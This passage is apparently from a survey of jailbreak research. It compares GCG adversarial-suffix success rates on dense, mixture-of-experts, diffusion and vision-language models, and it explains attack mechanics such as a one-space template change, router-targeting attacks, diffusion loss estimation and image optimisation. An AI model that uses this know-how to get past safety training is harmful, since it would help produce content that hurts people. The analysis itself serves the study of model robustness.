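| Llama 3.2-1B | AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | Code | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AdvBench | not reported | 4.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Code | not reported | 12.3% |

The ASR falls at each step up in size, and Tan and colleagues suggest that larger models have more complicated loss surfaces on which the search gets stuck. They did not measure the surfaces, and the effect of size cannot be isolated with only three models, each from a different developer with its own safety training. GPT-OSS-20B is also an MoE model, so the biggest drop on AdvBench, from 39.9% to 4.0%, coincides with a change of architecture and could be explained equally well by routing.

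GPT-OSS-20B also writes out its reasoning before it replies, so an agreeing opening may not commit it to an answer as firmly as it commits a model that replies at once. The judge that looks for refusal phrases didn't work on this model because its reasoning rarely contained them, so Tan and colleagues relied on GPT-4o alone to judge it.

The results on code requests weaken the explanation based on size, even for the two small models. With GPT-4o as the judge, attacks on Llama 3.2-1B had a success rate 22.7 points lower than attacks on Qwen2.5-0.5B on AdvBench, but only 2.7 points lower on code. A more complicated loss surface should have hindered the search on both kinds of request. The pattern makes more sense if Llama's safety training covered AdvBench-style requests better than requests for code.

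Tan and colleagues say that models of every size are more vulnerable to code requests, and they suggest that harmful intent is harder for models to recognise in code. The difference is large for Llama 3.2-1B. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, it is 3.5 points with GPT-4o as the judge, about one standard deviation between runs, and it disappears with the other judge. For GPT-OSS-20B, the ASR is three times as high for code requests as for other requests, for which it is very low.

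All three searches were also short, with 200 steps and batches of 100. That is 20,000 evaluations each, about 8% of the number in Zou and colleagues' runs. Stopping early might lower the success rate more on a hard model than on an easy one, so the short searches may explain part of the gap between the models. The 4.0% success rate on GPT-OSS-20B shows that GCG can succeed on a model of that size, as Tan and colleagues emphasise, but it is not a good estimate of how often a full-length search would succeed.

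### GCG baselines from 2026

Papers that propose a new attack usually run ordinary GCG for comparison, and these baselines are the main source of recent figures. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched for one universal string over 20 HarmBench requests and tested it on the benchmark's 200 standard requests. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 43.7% with Llama 2-7B, averaged over three runs, and on 70.5% with Yi-1.5-9B, another dense chat model. According to the paper's caption, the deviations printed beside the Yi results are placeholders, so that model has no usable error estimate.

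The Llama 2 figure is useful because two earlier papers had measured nearly the same thing.

| Study | Test requests | Judge | Universal ASR on Llama 2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench | Whether the reply makes a reasonable attempt | 84% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 200 from HarmBench | Trained classifier | 20% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 200 from HarmBench | The same classifier | 43.7% |

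These results for one model and one kind of attack differ by as much as 64 points, about as large as the gap between Llama 2-7B and Vicuna-7B under universal GCG in HarmBench. The requests and the judge may explain part of the difference between the first two rows, but they cannot explain the difference between the last two. Xiao and colleagues placed the optimised string before the request and used a prompt that also explicitly asked for the agreeing opening, which probably made the model easier to attack. Abstracts seldom include such details, but a comparison of a dense model in one paper with an MoE model in another would depend heavily on them.

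Ciosek and colleagues chose Llama 2-7B (2023), Qwen2.5-3B (2024) and Qwen3-4B (2025) to represent different degrees of hardening. Besides the short GCG searches described earlier, they tried an attack that shifts the input embeddings directly, without having to turn them back into tokens. With ten gradient steps, it succeeded on 72.1% of HarmBench requests for Qwen2.5-3B, 49.3% for Llama 2-7B and 35.6% for Qwen3-4B, with margins of error between 5 and 6 percentage points.

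The embedding attack helps distinguish failures of GCG's token search from resistance in the model itself, although it is not a suffix attack and its altered embeddings cannot be typed into a chat window. It can shift embeddings slightly in any direction, so it avoids GCG's problem of misranked token swaps. Qwen3-4B was still the hardest of the three models to attack, and it was also far harder than Qwen2.5-3B in the GCG searches, so its resistance to GCG is unlikely to be only a failure of token search. The exact percentages deserve less weight than the order of the models, because shifts of the same size may not be equivalent in different models.

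The two Qwen models are dense, similar in size, and one generation apart. However, newer models are not always safer against GCG. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues described earlier, Qwen3-8B had a higher ASR than Llama 2-7B under both judges. All these 2026 figures come from models with at most 9 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about large dense models with recent safety training.

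### A template change with no search at all

The differences among dense models might come from the search, with some networks giving GCG better gradients than others, or from how easily each model can be made to stop refusing. An experiment without gradients helps to separate these explanations. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) added a single space to the end of the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message and marks where the reply should begin. Users of a chat service cannot normally edit the template, and Lin and colleagues present the change as a probe of the models rather than a practical attack.

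They tested it on 100 AdvBench requests, using a judge that checks for refusal phrases. Its verdicts matched their own reading on 74 of 80 replies. The table shows their results alongside the HarmBench figures for individual GCG. The requests and judges differ, so only large differences in the results are meaningful.

| Model | Template unchanged | One space added | Individual GCG in HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
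| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% | 90% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 72% | 87% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% | 88% |
| Llama 2-7B | 0% | 0% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2-13B | 0% | 0% | 28% |

Adding a single space to the input produces an even larger gap in attack success rate between Vicuna and Llama 2 than GCG does. This test uses no gradients, so the router in an MoE model could not affect it by interfering with them. The success rate for Mixtral, the only MoE model that Lin and colleagues included, rose from 22% to 79%. Among the other dense models, the original Llama-7B rose from 1% to 92%, while Llama 3-8B rose only from 0% to 3%. Qwen2-72B rose from 0% to 37%, so a large model can be vulnerable too.

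Lin and colleagues attribute the effect to the models' pretraining text. Tokenizers normally merge a space with the word that follows it, and a space that is its own token usually comes before a number. A lone space at the start of a reply therefore makes a model likely to begin a numbered list, and replies that begin as lists tend not to become refusals. With the extra space, the first token was a number in 82% of Vicuna-7B's replies and 97% of Mistral-7B's. Llama 2's predictions hardly changed. It already began every reply with a space before the extra one was added, and Lin and colleagues suspect it learned to do this during some step of its fine-tuning.

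They tested that explanation by fine-tuning two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 general instructions, adding a space before each training example for only one copy. That copy's ASR was 23%, and the other's was 99%. The protection did not extend fully to other punctuation marks.

Llama 2's perfect score is therefore partly an accident of formatting, so it would be wrong to treat the table as a ranking of safety training. A detail that most developers would not think to record changed the ASR by 76 points between two copies with the same network, instructions and training method. If one copy had been a dense model and the other an MoE model, a researcher could easily have attributed the difference to the router.

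### How much is left for architecture to explain

In a rough calculation from the HarmBench results, differences between dense model families account for about 99% of the variance in individual GCG success rates, and differences between sizes within a family account for the remaining 1%. The calculation covers 13 models from the six dense families that have results for at least two sizes. Grouping 13 unrelated numbers into six families would attribute about 42% of the variance to family by chance, so the number of groups alone does not explain the result.

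Model families differ in their original training data and in small design choices, as well as in safety training. The fine-tuned Llama models share a design and still differ by 55 points, so design can't explain that gap. The two models built on Mistral 7B also share their initial weights, so only fine-tuning can explain the 90.5-point gap between them.

A dense model and an MoE model from different developers could therefore differ by 50 points for reasons unrelated to routing. Matching their fine-tuning would remove most of that uncertainty, while matching their sizes would remove little. Running both through the same test would also remove the differences in protocol that gave Llama 2 three very different universal ASRs. The closest match in HarmBench is Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, which come from one developer and had no specific safety training, but Mazeika and colleagues did not run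 white-box GCG on Mixtral.

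## White-box experiments on mixture-of-experts models

Two papers from 2026 report white-box GCG experiments on MoE models, including Mixtral. Both propose new attacks that target the router and use ordinary GCG for comparison. Xu and Belguith tested seven MoE models. *MISROUTER* (Fei, He and colleagues, 2026) tested six, five of which Xu and Belguith also tested. The table lists the models by release date.

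| Model | Release | No suffix, Xu and Belguith | GCG, Xu and Belguith (StrongREJECT) | GCG, Fei and colleagues (StrongREJECT) | GCG, Fei and colleagues (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 14.6% | 32.3% | 10.0% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | January 2024 | 19.8% | 78.6% | 53.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | March 2024 | 4.2% | 21.1% | 63.3% | 76.0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | August 2024 | 3.2% | 6.2% | 46.7% | 44.0% |
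| Hunyuan-A13B | June 2025 | 2.6% | 8.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Pangu Pro MoE | June 2025 | 5.2% | 7.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | July 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2025 | not tested | not tested | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | | 7.1% | 21.9% | 28.9% | 31.0% |

Xu and Belguith's average GCG success rate of 21.9% depends heavily on DeepSeek-MoE. The average falls to 12.5% without that model, and the median of all seven models is 8.0%. On Qwen3, Phi-3.5, Hunyuan and Pangu, adding the suffix raised the success rate by between 0 and 5.4 percentage points.

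The two papers' results differ much more on most individual models than on average. Their average GCG success rates over the five shared models are 27.6% and 34.7%, about 7 points apart, but their results for Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE, Phi-3.5 and Qwen1.5 differ by 22 to 42 points. The rank correlation across those four models is exactly zero. The results match only for Qwen3, where GCG never succeeded.

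### Why the two studies disagree

Both papers use StrongREJECT requests, but their tests differ in most other ways.

| | Xu and Belguith | Fei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Search | One universal suffix per model, optimised over 16 requests | Apparently one search per request |
| Position of the string | After the request | Unclear |
| StrongREJECT requests tested | 313 | Probably 60 |
| Judge | Llama Guard 3, with a second classifier and people for doubtful cases | Llama Guard 3 alone |

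It is unclear where Fei and colleagues placed the optimised tokens in their GCG runs. Their paper describes GCG as adding a suffix, but it also reports a run on Qwen1.5-MoE that reduces their own method to GCG's objective. The attack success rates from that run, 76.0% and 63.3%, are identical to those they list for GCG. Their method puts a ten-token string before the request. If the matching figures come from the same run, their GCG strings were half as long as Xu and Belguith's and came before the request instead of after it. *SlotGCG* (2026) reports that the position of the optimised tokens affects how often the attack works on dense models.

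The number of requests is also inferred. Every StrongREJECT percentage in Fei and colleagues' results is a multiple of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 requests, and the AdvBench percentages fit a set of 50. With 60 requests, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points, which is wide but too small to explain gaps of 22 to 42 points.

Xu and Belguith's larger test has a different weakness, which is that it used only one suffix per model. Testing on 313 requests measures each suffix precisely, but a lucky or unlucky search shifts all 313 results together. Zhang and Wei found a standard deviation of 15 points on Vicuna. Variation that large could explain much of the disagreement over Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE, though it would less easily explain the gaps of about 40 points on Phi-3.5 and Qwen1.5.

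The choice between universal and individual strings probably matters too. In HarmBench, individual GCG beat universal GCG on almost every dense model, by as much as 30.5 points. This would explain why Fei and colleagues got higher ASRs on Phi-3.5 and Qwen1.5, but not why they got lower ones on Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE. No setup difference that moves every model's ASR in the same direction can explain both results, so there must be at least two factors, or one whose effect depends on the model. A shorter string might be one of them, but neither paper varied these settings for GCG, so their results don't show how much each setting contributed to the gaps.

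The judge probably doesn't explain the differences between the two papers' ASRs. Both relied mostly on Llama Guard 3, a Meta classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, decided against using it as a second judge because of reports that it misses many successful jailbreaks. If those reports are right, both sets of ASRs may be too low. But if the classifier misses the same share of a model's harmful replies in both papers, it lowers both ASRs for that model by the same proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged. That would not explain why Fei and colleagues' ASR is 7.5 times Xu and Belguith's on Phi-3.5 but about a third of it on Mixtral. Xu and Belguith also ran extra checks, partly to remove false positives, which could have lowered their ASRs somewhat.

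Disagreement on this scale is normal for GCG. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists five published ASRs for GCG on AdvBench, all for the dense model Llama 2-7B, ranging from 23.7% to 88%. Even without the 88%, which Zou and colleagues measured on the requests used in their search, the spread is 44 points. The largest gap between the two MoE papers is 42 points, so it doesn't need an explanation specific to MoE models. A single paper's ASR for one MoE model is therefore a poor guide to how that model would fare in another test.

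### Does sparse routing protect a model?

Xu and Belguith claim that routing makes GCG ineffective. Their averages seem to support this claim when compared with HarmBench, where GCG succeeded on around 80% to 90% of requests for many dense models, but their individual results are harder to reconcile with it.

DeepSeek-MoE is the clearest evidence that top-K routing does not stop GCG by itself. Its router picks 6 of 64 experts for each token, yet one universal suffix succeeded on 78.6% of requests. That is within the range of universal GCG on the dense Vicuna, Koala and Qwen models in HarmBench, which runs from 73.3% to 85.2%. The suffix added 58.8 points to DeepSeek-MoE's ASR and 63.7 points to Vicuna-7B's. Xu and Belguith used 64,000 evaluations per suffix, a quarter of Zou and colleagues' budget, and the average ASR over the seven models Xu and Belguith tested was still rising when the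 searches ended.

Routing could still make GCG less effective than it would otherwise be. Comparing MoE models with one another cannot settle this because they all have routers, though they differ in how much of the network the router controls.

| Model | Routed experts | Experts chosen per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | none |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 64 | 6 | 2 |
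| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 4 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 16 | 2 | none |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 64 | 8 | 1 |
| Pangu Pro MoE | 64 | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | none |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 4 | none |

If routing hampers GCG, the attack should do better on models with shared experts, which behave like a dense layer. At first sight, two sets of results fit this prediction. In Fei and colleagues' StrongREJECT results, the two models with shared experts have the two highest ASRs. In Xu and Belguith's results, the four models with shared experts have an average ASR of 28.8%, compared with 12.8% for the three without.

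The pattern does not hold when the models are split by age. In Xu and Belguith's test, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, both from early 2024, have an average ASR of 49.9%, while Hunyuan and Pangu, both from June 2025, average 7.7%. Shared experts make up a larger fraction of the experts that run on each token in Pangu than in DeepSeek-MoE, yet Pangu's ASR is less than a tenth as high. Shared experts may help the attacker, but evidently not enough to outweigh whatever changed between those models.

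Prompts written in advance give a better test because they don't depend on gradients, which a router can disrupt. Fei and colleagues tested three methods that use such prompts on the same StrongREJECT requests, with the same judge.

| Model | GCG | Range over three prompting methods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.0% to 3.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0% | 0.0% to 1.7% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 46.7% | 3.3% to 23.3% |
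| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.0% | 58.3% to 63.3% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 63.3% | 50.0% to 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 53.3% | 35.0% to 81.7% |

The prompting methods failed almost as completely as GCG on GPT-OSS and Qwen3. Interference with gradients can't explain the prompting methods' failure, so it is unlikely to be the main reason for GCG's zero success rates either. These two models refuse more firmly, at least against these kinds of attacks.

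Mixtral is different, because prompts that involve no search succeeded about six times as often as GCG. The model could be made to answer, but GCG usually failed to find a string that did so. This would be expected if the router disrupted the search. But Phi-3.5-MoE uses the same plain routing, with two experts per token and none shared, and there GCG did at least twice as well as any of the prompts. A search can also fail on a dense model that is easy to attack by other means, as HarmBench's results for Orca 2 showed. The Mixtral result also comes from one model in one study, and Xu and Belguith report an ASR three times as high for the same model.

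In both papers, attacks aimed at the router succeeded more often on average than GCG did. A low attack success rate under GCG is therefore weak evidence that a model would withstand a search designed for that model.

### Newer models and their safety training

A model's age predicts Xu and Belguith's results better than any feature of its router. GCG's attack success rate (ASR) was at least 21.1% on each of their three oldest models and at most 8.0% on each of the four newer ones. If ASR were unrelated to age, the three oldest models would have the three highest ASRs only one time in 35. The rank correlation between release date and ASR is about −0.85.

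Release date is only a proxy for safety training, which developers seldom describe in enough detail to compare. A more direct measure is how often a model complies without a suffix. In Xu and Belguith's results, this rate has a rank correlation of 0.82 with the ASR under GCG. DeepSeek-MoE and Mixtral complied most often without a suffix and had the highest ASRs with one, while Qwen3 was lowest on both. Xu and Belguith cite Mixtral's 14.6% compliance rate without a suffix as a sign of weak safety training when they explain why their own attack works well on it.

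Fei and colleagues' results only partly fit the pattern of newer models being harder to attack. GCG never succeeded on GPT-OSS and Qwen3, their two models from 2025, but it succeeded at least once on each of the others. Phi-3.5 doesn't fit the pattern, since it came out eight months after Mixtral and had an ASR more than four times as high on StrongREJECT. Without an adversarial suffix, none of the six models complied with more than 13.3% of requests, so differences in baseline compliance can explain less of the variation in these results.

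Fei and colleagues' 0.0% for GPT-OSS-20B on AdvBench is compatible with Tan and colleagues' 4.0%. Even if the true success rate were 4%, a test on 50 requests would produce no successes about one time in eight. The same caution applies to Fei and colleagues' zeros for Qwen3. Xu and Belguith's zero on 313 requests is firmer evidence, and makes a true rate above about 1% unlikely for the suffix they tested.

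Xu and Belguith class Hunyuan and Pangu as models that, like GPT-OSS, write out their reasoning before replying, which may make GCG's target less useful regardless of their safety training. All three models are from 2025, so the effects of reasoning and release date are hard to separate. The version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that both papers tested is an exception, since it replies without a separate reasoning stage and still had an ASR of zero.

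Resistance to GCG also may not protect a model against other attacks. Liang and colleagues measured several jailbreaks on a Qwen3-30B-A3B model, possibly an earlier release, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. An attack that uses one language model to revise prompts until they work succeeded 85.0% of the time, and rewriting requests to be persuasive succeeded 78.6%. These rates are far above those Fei and colleagues found for their prompting methods on Qwen3, and the difference may come from the attacks, the judge or the release. Either way, a model family on which GCG scores zero is vulnerable to other attacks, as the dense model R2D2 was in HarmBench.

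Newer dense models can resist GCG just as well. In *Sockpuppetting*, requests with a GCG-optimised string did about as well on Gemma and Llama 3.1 as requests without one. The paper gives several possible reasons, including a rule that stopped its searches early and the likelihood that developers now train models against well-known attacks such as GCG. GCG's failure to add much on Hunyuan, Pangu or Qwen3 is not unique to MoE models.

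Newer safety training fits more of the results than the other explanations so far. However, the evidence is a correlation across eight models from seven developers, who also changed many other things between 2023 and 2025.

### The number of experts

More experts could plausibly help or hurt the attacker. With many small experts, there are more near-ties in the routing scores where a token swap could change which expert is selected, so the gradient may be wrong more often. But each expert also contributes less to the output, so an error in predicting whether one is selected may matter less. Xu and Belguith explain their own attack's results by suggesting that models with many experts are easier to attack because their experts are more specialised, though they note Mixtral as an exception.

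GCG's results show no such trend. Xu and Belguith report ASRs of 78.6%, 8.0% and 7.4% for DeepSeek-MoE, Hunyuan and Pangu, which each have 64 routed experts. This range is nearly as wide as the range across the whole study. The rank correlation between the number of experts and the ASR is −0.37, which is weak for seven models. Its sign depends on Qwen3, which has the most experts and is also the newest model.

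The share of experts that run on each token is no better at predicting attack success. Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3 both use between 6% and 7% of their routed experts for a given token. GCG's ASRs on Qwen1.5-MoE were 21.1% and 63.3% in the two StrongREJECT tests, but it never succeeded on Qwen3. Phi-3.5, Hunyuan, Pangu and GPT-OSS all use one expert in eight, and their ASRs range from 0.0% to 46.7%. The amount of computation per token is not a good predictor either. DeepSeek-MoE uses 2.8 billion parameters for each token and Qwen3 uses 3.3 billion, yet DeepSeek-MoE has the highest ASR in Xu and Belguith's test and Qwen3 has the lowest.

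Eight models are too few to rule out a modest effect, especially since expert count, release date and developer vary together. A large effect should have been visible among the three models with 64 experts, unless differences in their training masked it.

### Dense models for comparison

Neither paper ran GCG on a dense model, so neither can show how much the router contributes to a low ASR. Tan and colleagues' dense models cannot serve as controls because they are far smaller than GPT-OSS and come from other developers. The closest substitute is to use results from different papers to compare an MoE model with a dense one from the same developer, which is possible for three pairs of models.

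| MoE model | GCG on the MoE model | Dense model | GCG on the dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0% in both papers | Qwen3-8B | 28% or 74%, depending on the judge |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 21.1% universal; 63.3% and 76.0% in Fei and colleagues | Qwen-7B | 73.3% universal; 79.5% individual |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32.3% universal; 10.0% and 18.0% in Fei and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 83.9% universal; 88% individual |

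The Qwen3-8B figures are from Nguyen and colleagues, who used 50 AdvBench requests, and the other dense-model results are from HarmBench. All three pairs appear to favour the MoE model.

The two Qwen3 models differ in training as well as architecture. Both papers tested the July 2025 release of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had its own round of training. Xu and Belguith also tested a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that reasons before it replies. Without a suffix, that version complied with 6.4% of requests, whereas the July release complied with none. The two versions have the same number of experts and the same kind of router, so training must explain the difference. Training could also explain some of the gap between the July release and Qwen3-8B.

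The two papers differ on how much safer Qwen1.5-MoE is than a comparable dense model. Alibaba promoted it as matching a dense model of 7 billion parameters, so Qwen-7B is a reasonable comparison in ability, though it belongs to the previous generation. The MoE model's ASR is 52 points lower in the universal results, but the gap is only 3.5 points in the individual results on AdvBench-style requests. Read alone, one paper could suggest that routing is a strong defence, and the other that it barely matters.

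The best circumstantial evidence that routing hinders GCG comes from comparing Mixtral with Mistral 7B. In Lin and colleagues' gradient-free test, the extra space had a larger effect on Mixtral than on Mistral, so the MoE model was, if anything, the easier target. Yet GCG's attack success rates are at least 50 percentage points lower on Mixtral than on Mistral 7B.

Part of that gap comes from differences between the tests. Without a suffix, Mistral 7B complied with 46% of HarmBench's requests, and Mixtral complied with 14.6% of Xu and Belguith's. Subtracting those baselines leaves a gain of 37.9 points from universal GCG on Mistral and 17.7 on Mixtral. The remaining difference of about 20 points is smaller than the differences between papers that tested the same Llama 2 model, and about as large as the disagreement between results for Mixtral. Running one protocol on both models would be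 a much better test. Anyone able to run GCG on Mixtral can also run it on Mistral 7B, which is smaller.

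## Experiments on diffusion and multimodal models

Every model discussed so far generates text from left to right and takes only tokens as input. Diffusion language models don't generate text in that order, and multimodal models also accept images. Testing them helps show how much the attack depends on each property.

### The loss of a diffusion language model

GCG's loss is simple to calculate for an ordinary model because the model writes the target's tokens in a fixed order. A masked diffusion model, such as the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA used in all the diffusion tests below, has no fixed order. On each pass it predicts a token for every blank, keeps a random selection of the predictions and blanks out the rest again. Yamabe and Sakuma (2025), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, point out that the probability of a reply therefore combines every sequence of passes that could have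 produced it. Even if the model kept only one token per pass, it could fill in a ten-token opening in 3,628,800 orders. Summing the probabilities of all these sequences is impractical, so GCG can't use an exact loss or gradient.

The usual substitute is an estimate from random samples. Neyroud and Corley (2026), in *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, used the one in LLaDA's own code:

loss ≈ average of (1/t) × Σ −log p(target token | prompt and visible tokens), summed over the blanked positions

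Each sample blanks out a random selection of the target's tokens, and t is the fraction blanked out. Suppose the target is the two-token reply "Of course", and a sample is equally likely to blank out one token or both. When both are blank, the model gives the first token a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.1. When only the first is blank, the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and when only the second is blank, the model gives it 0.5.

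| Blanked tokens | Chance of this sample | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/2 | 3.91 |
| First only | 1/4 | 0.21 |
| Second only | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| Average | | 2.36 |

For the same prompt, the loss estimated from a single sample can range from 0.21 to 3.91. More samples reduce the noise, but halving the error takes four times as many.

This noise weakens GCG's exact evaluation of each candidate, which an MoE router leaves intact. On a diffusion model, the evaluation is also an estimate, and the candidate with the lowest estimate in a large batch may have scored low by chance. The evaluation also takes a lot of compute. Neyroud and Corley cite 128 samples as the recommended number for each estimate, which would turn the 256,000 evaluations in Zou and colleagues' runs into about 33 million.

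### A small study of LLaDA

Neyroud and Corley tried three versions of the attack on LLaDA. Two use a suffix, and the third, which they call a prefix attack, changes words within the request itself.

| Version | What the search changes | Candidates evaluated on LLaDA, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | Tokens in the request | 125 |
| Random suffix | 20 tokens after the request | 1,920 |
| Seeded suffix | 20 tokens already optimised on Qwen 2.5, an ordinary model | 480 |

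Neyroud and Corley tested 50 AdvBench requests that the model had not answered harmfully without an attack. The prefix version of the attack succeeded much more often than either suffix version. The suffixes mostly failed, often producing repetitive, unrelated or meaningless text. They show the success rates only in a bar chart, without exact figures.

The prefix result is weak evidence about suffix attacks. Changing a word in the request can change its meaning. The search also generated a reply for every candidate and stopped at the first harmful one, so each request had up to 125 chances to succeed, which raises the attack success rate even if the gradient doesn't help. The suffix searches, by contrast, generated replies only for candidates whose estimated loss passed a threshold.

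The suffix failures are weak evidence too. The longer of the two searches on LLaDA evaluated less than 1% as many candidates as Zou and colleagues did, so it might have failed on many dense models. Neyroud and Corley did not run the same search on an ordinary model for comparison. They also used LLaDA's base version, which is not fine-tuned to follow instructions, because the fine-tuned version was too slow to test and their attacks on it overwhelmingly failed. They reported a 93.65% refusal rate for the base model on AdvBench before any attack, but they counted every harmless output, including nonsense, as a refusal.

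Neyroud and Corley's reported results also contain an error. They give a gap of 11 percentage points between the share of prefix searches that found a harmful reply at any point and the share whose final prompt produced one. Each of the 50 requests is worth 2 points, so the gap must be an even number.

Neyroud and Corley conclude that the loss was a poor guide to success. In one set of ten altered prompts, the loss ranged from about 25 to 117, and the only prompt that worked had the third-highest loss. Sampling noise may not be the main reason, because they found that using fewer samples did not make the loss more erratic. Changing a word in a request can also change its meaning enough to make the target less likely, which would raise the true loss.

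### Larger tests on diffusion models

At least two teams had published tests of GCG on diffusion language models before Neyroud and Corley wrote that no such literature existed. Yamabe and Sakuma ran GCG with sampled losses for 500 steps on three models, using a 20-token suffix and GPT-4o as the judge. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later tested LLaDA-1.5, a newer version of LLaDA. Both teams used JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests.

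| Model | Study | ASR with no suffix | ASR with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA Instruct | Yamabe and Sakuma | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | Yamabe and Sakuma | 1.0% | 12.5% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | He and colleagues | 10% or 19%, depending on the judge | 16% |
| MMaDA | Yamabe and Sakuma | 79.7% | 85.3% |

He and colleagues compare their 16% with about 50% for Llama 3-8B, a dense model, and argue that diffusion gives a model some built-in protection. But the 50% comes from another paper, and *Sockpuppetting* collects published figures for one dense model that vary by more than that gap. GCG's results on the LLaDA models are also not unusually low for safety-trained models, since they fall between those for R2D2 and Llama 2 under individual GCG in HarmBench. MMaDA, which Yamabe and Sakuma describe as unaligned, complied with most requests before any attack, so diffusion alone does not make a model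 refuse.

A poor result for GCG can also mean that the attack doesn't suit the model. *Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models* makes this point about failed attacks on diffusion models in general. Yamabe and Sakuma provide direct evidence for it. With the same requests and judge, a version of GCG with a different objective succeeded far more often on both LLaDA models. The low success rates in the table therefore reflect the sampled loss as well as the models' training. The sampled version also took more than four hours per request.

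Other attacks also get around LLaDA's refusals easily. Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, tested eight prompt-only attacks, and each succeeded on 57% to 77% of AdvBench requests under the StrongREJECT judge. A study by He and colleagues found much lower rates, 12% and 18%, for two other prompting attacks on JailbreakBench, but a third kind of prompt succeeded most of the time.

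Differences between diffusion models may come from the autoregressive models that some of them are built from. Some developers start with an autoregressive model's weights instead of training from scratch, and Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* that the resulting diffusion models inherit the original's safety neurons, the small set of units involved in refusing. When He and colleagues tested models on JailbreakBench requests without an attack, Dream, a diffusion model built from Qwen2.5, complied with none of them, while the original LLaDA complied with 15%. Running GCG on both Dream and Qwen2.5 would test the effect of diffusion better than comparing LLaDA with Llama 3, though Dream's later training would still be a difference.

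### Does the opening still commit the model?

He and colleagues found that LLaDA-1.5 often started to agree to a harmful request but ended up refusing it. Words such as "Sure" appeared in early passes, and later passes corrected them. The researchers forced the model to fill in its reply strictly from left to right to make the comparison with ordinary models fairer, so the attack's low success rate can't be due to the model filling in words out of order.

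He and colleagues suggest that each pass moves the reply closer to safety. They define a reply's distance from safety as the probability that it is unsafe, and assume that every pass multiplies this distance by some factor below 1. If the distance began at 0.8 and each pass cut it by a tenth, it would be under 0.03 after 32 passes. This result depends on the assumption. The measured distance did fall during GCG attacks, but they counted a reply as safe when it contained a phrase from a list. A refusal that is still half blank may not contain one yet, so the distance could fall just because the model is finishing a refusal it had already begun.

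Yamabe and Sakuma found that later passes do not reliably correct for harmful tokens introduced early. They tested this by altering the generation process directly, which someone who can only write prompts cannot do. Planting a single token from a harmful reply after the first of 128 passes raised LLaDA Instruct's ASR from 2% to 21%. When they intervened at the sixteenth pass, with more tokens in place, the ASR was above 80% on all three models. Once LLaDA keeps a token, it never blanks it out again, so later passes can only correct the reply around that token. The two studies are compatible, since the model still gave a harmless reply to 79% of requests after one planted token.

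Xie and colleagues tested where in the reply a fixed phrase has the most effect. When they placed an agreeing phrase at the start of LLaDA's reply, the model often returned to refusing after a few words. It was more effective to place a phrase from the middle of a set of instructions further into the reply, and the model sometimes abandoned a refusal it had already begun. The opening words of a reply seem to matter less than the middle in a diffusion model.

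However, a suffix has little control over the middle of the reply. Xie and colleagues adapted GCG to LLaDA and ran it on 100 AdvBench requests. It succeeded on 33% when the target was an opening that agreed to the request, but on only 2% when the target was a phrase starting at the thirtieth token. In the second case, the loss stayed high throughout the search. They attribute this to the order in which the model fills in its reply. Over 32 passes, the average position of newly filled tokens moved almost steadily from left to right, for both harmless and harmful requests. Dream and MMaDA also tended to fill in their replies from left to right.

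Diffusion models are therefore closer to left-to-right generation in practice than their design requires, which would explain why a suffix aimed at the opening works at all. This order is a less certain explanation for the 2%. Many sentences could fill the first 29 positions, and few would lead naturally to one exact phrase at the thirtieth. GCG might have the same difficulty with an ordinary left-to-right model, but Xie and colleagues' comparison covers only LLaDA.

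### Images as a continuous input

A vision-language model takes an image along with text. One network turns the image into vectors, and a small connector converts these into embeddings like those the language model normally gets from tokens. Because pixel values are continuous, an attacker can follow the gradient directly, without GCG's shortlist of candidate tokens or its token swaps. The resulting embeddings also don't have to match any token in the vocabulary.

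Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open models. They optimised each image over many harmful requests at once, targeting whole harmful replies instead of just an agreeing opening. In white-box tests, the image always succeeded against the model under attack in fewer than 500 gradient steps, whether or not the underlying language model had safety training. Attacking eight models with one image took about as many steps as attacking one.

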